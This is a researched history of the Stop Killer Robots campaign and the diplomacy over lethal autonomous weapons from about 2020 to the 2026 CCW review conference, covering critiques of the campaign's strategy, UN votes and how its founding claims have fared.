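Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with the way the campaign recruited and lobbied. By May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had put the weapons on his disarmament agenda. But only 30 states supported a ban, most of them in the Global South, and Austria was the only one in the European Union. Research on international norms suggests that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of states, including some influential ones, accept it. Rosert and Sauer therefore thought it too early to leave the CCW.

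Their most important objection was that a landmine is a recognisable kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers will soon be able to add to almost any weapon and that may operate for only some tasks. A pilot might choose an armed drone's targets in the morning and leave the choice to its software in the afternoon. Nobody looking at the drone could tell the difference, and its missiles would cause the same injuries. To stigmatise a weapon, campaigners need a clear line between what is forbidden and what is allowed, but here the line depends on how people use the machine.

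The name "killer robots" obscures this by suggesting a distinct type of machine. Rosert and Sauer called the name "a double-edged sword", because the futuristic image that appealed to the media also let opponents of a ban dismiss the Geneva talks as premature.

They saw a similar weakness in the campaign's legal argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The same reasoning had worked against landmines, which explode under whoever steps on them. But if engineers build a weapon that can make this distinction as well as a soldier can, a government could defend it by the campaign's own standard.

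Rosert and Sauer advised the campaign to lead with its moral objection, which they based on human dignity and which holds no matter how accurate the machine is. They wanted it to demand a rule requiring meaningful human control over weapons instead of a ban on a type of weapon. They also suggested staying in the CCW and pressing for majority votes, since consensus is customary there but not strictly required.

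Improving technology could still weaken some versions of the dignity argument. Peter Asaro of ICRAC told a campaign meeting in 2021 that a computer "doesn't understand the value of a human life", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021). That is another claim about what machines cannot do. Horowitz and Macdonald had warned that states would argue about the word "meaningful", so a rule on human control would still need a definition. States that benefit from consensus would have every reason to resist a change to voting. Rosert and Sauer also compared the campaign only with successes, and they acknowledge that their method cannot show which factors matter most.

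The campaign does not seem to have published a reply, but it had already questioned the choice between a ban and a rule on control. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the CCW that the campaign considered them "two sides of the same coin", provided the control was "truly meaningful". Logically that is right, since a rule that people must control every weapon forbids any weapon they do not control. In practice they differ because a ban requires diplomats to define the forbidden machine, while a rule on control requires them to describe what a person has to do.

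### From a total ban to prohibitions and regulations

The campaign had begun to change its demand by the time the article appeared, as Rosert and Sauer acknowledged. At its 2013 launch it had called for a "preemptive and comprehensive ban", according to RTTNews' *Global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Launched*. The change began in November 2019 with Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a policy paper that Bonnie Docherty prepared with her law students.

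She proposed a treaty covering every weapon that uses sensors to determine what it attacks. It would ban those that by their nature cannot be kept under meaningful human control, such as systems too complex for their users to understand. States could keep the others under certain conditions. For example, an operator might have to understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to think, and the treaty might limit how long the weapon could operate, over what area and against which targets.

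In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a set of questions and answers on the proposal, Docherty (2020) applied the scheme to existing defences such as the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. She thought the treaty would be unlikely to restrict them because they work within tight limits, target munitions rather than people, and let a human override them.

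The old wording survived for a while alongside the new. In February 2020, the same month as Docherty's answers, Stop Killer Robots' *2020 Campaigners Kit* (2020) assured activists that the goal had not changed since the beginning. The campaign was therefore describing what it wanted in two ways:

- to its activists, as working to "preemptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons";
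- in its policy paper, as a treaty with "a combination of prohibitions and positive obligations".

These were more similar than they look, because the policy paper also aimed to ban "fully autonomous weapons", though it had changed what the term meant. In 2013 the term meant weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which could include a Phalanx in automatic mode. By 2019 it meant weapons that do so without meaningful human control, which excludes the Phalanx.

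The demand became stricter in one respect. The 2019 paper suggested that a treaty "could" also ban weapons that target people, even under human control. Docherty's answers included that ban outright, and in early 2021 Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, wrote in *Digital Dehumanisation* that it was one of the "three pillars" of the treaty. The ban partly addresses Rosert and Sauer's difficulty with categories because it depends on what a weapon attacks rather than how autonomous it is, though the distinction between people and objects is not perfectly clear, since a tank has people inside.

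The International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules in May 2021. By August, Richard Moyes of Article 36 was writing in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 2* (2021) of "the need for both prohibitions and regulations". Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021* (2024), which covers the period to March 2022, reports that 70 countries favoured a treaty combining the two.

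The 70 states that supported a treaty made up more than a third of the UN's 193 members, the share at which a norm is supposed to start spreading quickly. But they cannot be compared directly with the 30 that Rosert and Sauer counted in 2020, because those 30 supported a ban, while the treaty would allow some autonomous weapons. Some of the growth probably came from asking for something more governments could accept. The need for support from influential states also remained a problem, since the United States, Russia, Britain and Israel all opposed a binding protocol.

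### The new name and the old words

In March 2021, before the campaign changed its name, Mary Wareham stepped down as coordinator and returned to New Zealand, while continuing to work for Human Rights Watch. In *Passing the Baton*, she recalled that pundits had "instantly derided the Campaign's name" in 2012. Moyes took over, and Article 36, which had long promoted the idea of meaningful human control, now coordinated the staff, which grew to eight that year. Human Rights Watch kept its seat on the steering committee. Amnesty International and SEHLAC, a Latin American network, had joined since the launch, the Nobel Women's Initiative was no longer a member, and Pugwash left in August 2021. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Steve Goose had counted about 50 organisations in the coalition a year or so after the launch. It had since grown to 183.

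A new theme, "digital dehumanisation", appeared at about the same time. The campaign uses the term to mean reducing people to data points with software and then making decisions about them. Jones described autonomous weapons as the far end of a spectrum that includes facial recognition and predictive policing. She wrote that people "wouldn't be seen by killer robots — they would be processed". At the campaign's global meeting on 24 March 2021, the lawyer Thompson Chengeta asked whether anyone would be talking about race if a machine rather than a white policeman had killed George Floyd.

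The theme resembles the dignity argument that Rosert and Sauer had recommended, but they may not have inspired it. The campaign credited its own members, especially campaigners of colour, and Docherty's 2019 paper had already objected to weapons that represent people by their weight, heat or sound. The theme also extended the campaign beyond war to policing and border control. That gave it more potential allies, although the CCW deals with weapons of war.

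In October 2021 the campaign launched a new brand and website under the shorter name Stop Killer Robots. Fat Beehive's *Stop Killer Robots*, the design agency's account of the work, describes the old brand as "dated, with a dystopian feel", and aimed only at young men such as gamers, although the founders had chosen their original logo partly to weaken the association with Hollywood. The agency wanted to reach people in their teens, twenties and thirties, and studied brands such as Depop, a second-hand clothes app, and Oatly, which makes oat milk. It designed a round logo that serves as a full stop and alludes to the peace symbol. It also explored warmer photographs of people and built a tool that lets activists give their pictures a consistent style by laying the campaign's colours over any image. The agency's account does not rule out pictures of humanoid robots.

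The rebrand removed "Campaign to" but kept "Killer Robots", the words critics had complained about since 2013. Neither the annual report nor Fat Beehive's account gives a reason. Most likely, the name was well known after eight years and the campaign saw no need to give it up. The campaign does seem to recognise how odd the name sounds, as its mission statement begins, "We didn't expect a campaign to Stop Killer Robots to be needed".

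### The second failed conference

At the review conference of December 2021, two months after the relaunch, most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the conference gave the expert group only a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland and 15 other states complained that repeating earlier discussions did not do justice to the work already done. In a press release reproduced in UNA-UK's *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, the campaign accused the United States, Russia and a few others of holding the majority "hostage".

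Carpenter thought the failure would help the campaign, because it gave sympathetic states a reason to start again elsewhere. She predicted that when governments next met about a treaty, "it won't be in Geneva", but they met there again in March 2022. Russia's delegates could not travel, ostensibly because of sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia refused to adopt the agenda. That blocked the formal meeting for two of its five days, and delegates spent the other three in informal sessions behind closed doors. In July, Russia and India tried to stop NGOs from commenting on the draft report, but the chair overruled them.

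In June 2022 the campaign published *The Way Forward*, a briefing that urged governments to learn from earlier disarmament treaties but to respond to "the particular complexities of autonomy". That November, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued openly for leaving the CCW, the opposite of what Rosert and Sauer had advised. Human Rights Watch wanted a process with majority voting, a deadline and participants who shared the aim of a treaty. One or more sympathetic governments could set it up independently, as had happened with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Failing that, states could start it at the UN General Assembly, as they had with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

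## The treaty effort as the weapons enter use, 2023–2026

The UN General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023, a year after Human Rights Watch suggested it as a place to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly passed resolutions on the subject by large majorities but left the work on a treaty to the CCW. Meanwhile, armies were using more autonomy in combat, and it was becoming harder to imagine countries agreeing on a ban before the weapons were in use.

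### Large majorities in New York

The UN General Assembly votes on a disarmament resolution twice, first in its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, and then in the plenary, which adopts it. The plenary tallies below come from the records of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and of the 2024 and 2025 resolutions with the same title.

| Adopted | For | Against | Abstaining | Next step |
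|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | More work in the CCW |

Stop Killer Robots' own figure for 2026 is 163 states in favour, given in its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This probably comes from the First Committee, which votes some weeks before the plenary. The committee's earlier totals were 164 in 2023 (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023) and 161 in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). Support was therefore already near its maximum at the first vote and has hardly changed since.

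Russia and Belarus voted against the General Assembly's first two resolutions on autonomous weapons. India and Mali joined them in 2023 (Arab News, *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2023), and North Korea did in 2024 (United Nations). The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but a yes vote committed a government to little. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that the next resolution did not open treaty negotiations because a few states, above all the United States, vigorously opposed them. In 2025 the Assembly asked the CCW's members, in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, to finish their own draft "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the text "extremely disappointing".

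These majorities do not bind the CCW, because such Assembly resolutions are recommendations and the CCW is a separate treaty whose members decide by consensus. Russia can lose in the Assembly by 160 votes and still block the same proposal in the CCW. The Assembly could have opened treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, but the resulting treaty would have bound only the states that joined it.

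UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026, his last year in office. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, but the 2024 resolution, which Human Rights Watch quotes, mentions his repeated calls to "urgently conclude" them. Governments neither launched nor concluded negotiations in time.

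### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's expert group had made some progress before the conference. In 2023 the members told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands, as chair, put these elements into a "rolling text" and revised it each session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's own research arm.

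That month the group also agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Horowitz and Macdonald had predicted in 2017 that a definition would have to come before a ban, so the agreement removed one obstacle, at least formally.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the Seventh Review Conference to launch negotiations. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said in an interview for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the dispute arose from the European Union's speaking rights. Delegates met informally all week, and Rauf said they never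 formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

At the mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a treaty, up from 70 by early 2022 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Reuters also put support at "some 100 states" in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). But the campaign's count was far below the 163 states that had just backed the Assembly's resolution. Many governments that vote for the resolutions have evidently not committed themselves to a treaty.

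The closest account of the drafting is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He describes how the main proposal shrank:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
- By Thursday evening, the main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
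- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, after Russia had reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", what remained was "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

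Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and Reuters quoted him during the week as a critic of the draft. The meeting was closed, so he presumably relied on delegates for some of his account. AP and NPR confirm the outline. AP reports a "softened agreement" to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Imogen Foulkes, in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), reports the agenda dispute and an announcement at 4:30 a.m., and explains that the eventual rules could be binding or optional. Neither describes the fight over individual words. Rauf does, and like Løvold he attributes the loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" to Russia, though he may have heard this from the same delegates.

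Løvold perhaps overstates the importance of the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", since diplomats have used "elaborate" for drafting treaties before. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the convention in 2024. The loss of the word "protocol" was more serious, because a protocol would have been binding and an "instrument" need not be. The pro-treaty states had given up "protocol" before Russia's last objection. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing, according to the summary of its reporting in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

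The new mandate still goes a little further than its predecessors. The group was to work on "possible measures" in 2021 and on elements of an instrument in 2023, and it is now to work on the instrument itself. The group will report in 2028, when any state can again refuse to make the result binding.

### The American role and the campaign's reaction

Løvold's headline blames Russia and the United States equally, but by his own account only Russia held out at the end. AP likewise reports that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". The United States did oppose binding rules, and on the first day it proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international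 instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Russia's agreement alone would therefore not have been enough to produce a binding mandate.

The United States had hardened its position since voting for the 2023 resolution. In 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a separate resolution on military uses of AI, which passed 167 to 5 according to the United Nations. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that President Trump's National Security Strategy of that year promised American dominance in autonomous weapons. A month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The campaign had warned in 2013 that a ban would be much harder to obtain once governments had invested in the weapons. The American position in 2026 is consistent with that warning but only weakly confirms it, because the United States had opposed a binding protocol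 for years before it made these commitments.

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", though she granted that one could see the glass as half empty.

### Whether to leave the CCW

In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's Max Tegmark responded to the conference by urging states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Løvold also concluded that states would have to look elsewhere. They reasoned that the states that blocked a binding mandate in 2026 would have the same veto in 2028, and that nothing in the new mandate gave those states a reason to stop using it. Project Ploughshares'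 *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* points to the General Assembly as a more flexible forum, although three years of resolutions there had only sent the matter back to Geneva.

The difficulty is finding governments to go first. As late as September 2026, ministers at a New York forum sponsored by six governments were still calling for negotiations inside the CCW. Brazil, one of the seven countries behind the proposal for talks, argued for compromise on the last day. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told delegates, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to act, but he expects them to wait for the results of the 2027 and 2028 talks before starting anything like the Oslo Process, the Norwegian-led negotiations that banned cluster munitions. AP and NPR name no government that has offered to host such negotiations.

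A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would also begin without the countries whose weapons matter most. The landmine campaigners accepted this because they expected stigma to restrain the countries that stayed out. Relying on stigma is riskier with a weapon that Russia and the United States regard as part of their future arsenals. Supporters of leaving the CCW can reply that it offers no rules for those countries either, and that a treaty among willing countries would at least establish what the rules are.

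### Testing the founding claims

In 2013 the campaign said fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The Phalanx gun already made this doubtful under the campaign's own definition at the time. The claim was more plausible for what the campaigners feared most, a mobile weapon that hunts people.

Reports of such weapons appeared within a decade. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any drone had killed someone while operating this way. Fortune (2021) mentioned reports of similar munitions in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia, and of autonomous guns deployed by Israel in fighting with Hamas. In Ukraine, according to Project Ploughshares, both sides have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack.

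Sources disagree about how autonomous these weapons are in practice. Tegmark said in November 2026 that "slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". AP more cautiously cited activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had been used "in some select instances" but not widely. NPR described the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans "very remotely" in control for now.

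The disagreement is partly about facts, because armies keep information secret and manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their software can do. It is also about which weapons count as autonomous. If a pilot picks out a lorry on a screen, a person has chosen the target, even if software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link. The same drone is an autonomous weapon system if it searches an area and picks the lorry itself.

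Most drone casualties are therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons. NPR cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but that figure mostly concerns weapons with human operators. Deen's phrase "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" conflates the two, a confusion the founders had tried hard to prevent.

Software that recommends targets for people to approve is a separate case. According to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, the Lavender system produced a list of some 37,000 names in Gaza, and another system, Habsora, selected buildings. Lagona's *A Race Without Rules* relays their testimony that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, just long enough to check that the target was male, before signing the strike order. Neither system is an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each attack. But if the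 testimony is right, approval had become close to automatic. The campaign's later standard of meaningful human control describes this problem much better than its 2013 definition, which would not have covered it.

*Losing Humanity* forecast that fully autonomous weapons would arrive between 2032 and 2042. If the activists AP cites are right, the first ones arrived at least six years early. The forecast could still prove correct if the experts meant machines that could take over a soldier's work across a whole battlefield. The evidence suggests that the forecast was too late for small, cheap drones with narrow tasks, which are also the weapons a ban would now have to remove from use.

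No case has yet tested the claim that nobody would answer for a robot's crimes. A test would require an unlawful killing, proof that the machine had chosen the victim, and an attempt to hold somebody responsible. Even a failed prosecution would prove little, since many war crimes by human soldiers also go unpunished. The Red Cross's legal view differs from the campaign's early one. Its adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that "the commander remains accountable" and that a machine cannot be held accountable for breaking the law. On this view, someone is always responsible, and the practical problem is proving what that person knew and what the weapon did. A court considering Lavender would face a related question, whether 20 seconds was enough time for the officer who signed each order to review it.

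### The name in the 2026 coverage

By the time of the conference, "killer robots" needed little explanation. AP used the phrase without quotation marks in its headline "Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks", which ABC News and CNA also ran. NPR wrote of lethal autonomous weapons "often called 'killer robots'", and Reuters wrote of systems "sometimes dubbed" killer robots. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) and *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) put the phrase in quotation marks. Euronews used equivalents in its German, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese editions. AFP had been warier in September, when it wrote that the weapons were "killer robots to their critics", attributing the name to one side.

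The campaign's allies were less consistent in their terms than the newspapers. Tegmark said "slaughterbots", after his institute's film, and Løvold wrote of "AI weapons". Human Rights Watch had put "killer robots" on the cover of its first report, but its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) did not use the phrase in its title.

Journalists in many countries have adopted the name, and some no longer distance themselves from it. It is uncertain how much of this is due to the campaign, since reporters were using the phrase before the campaign existed. The name's popularity also isn't evidence that it has influenced governments. Wareham argued in 2014 that no government would want to look "pro-killer-robot", but the United States and Russia resisted binding rules in a week when headlines around the world used the phrase "killer robots".
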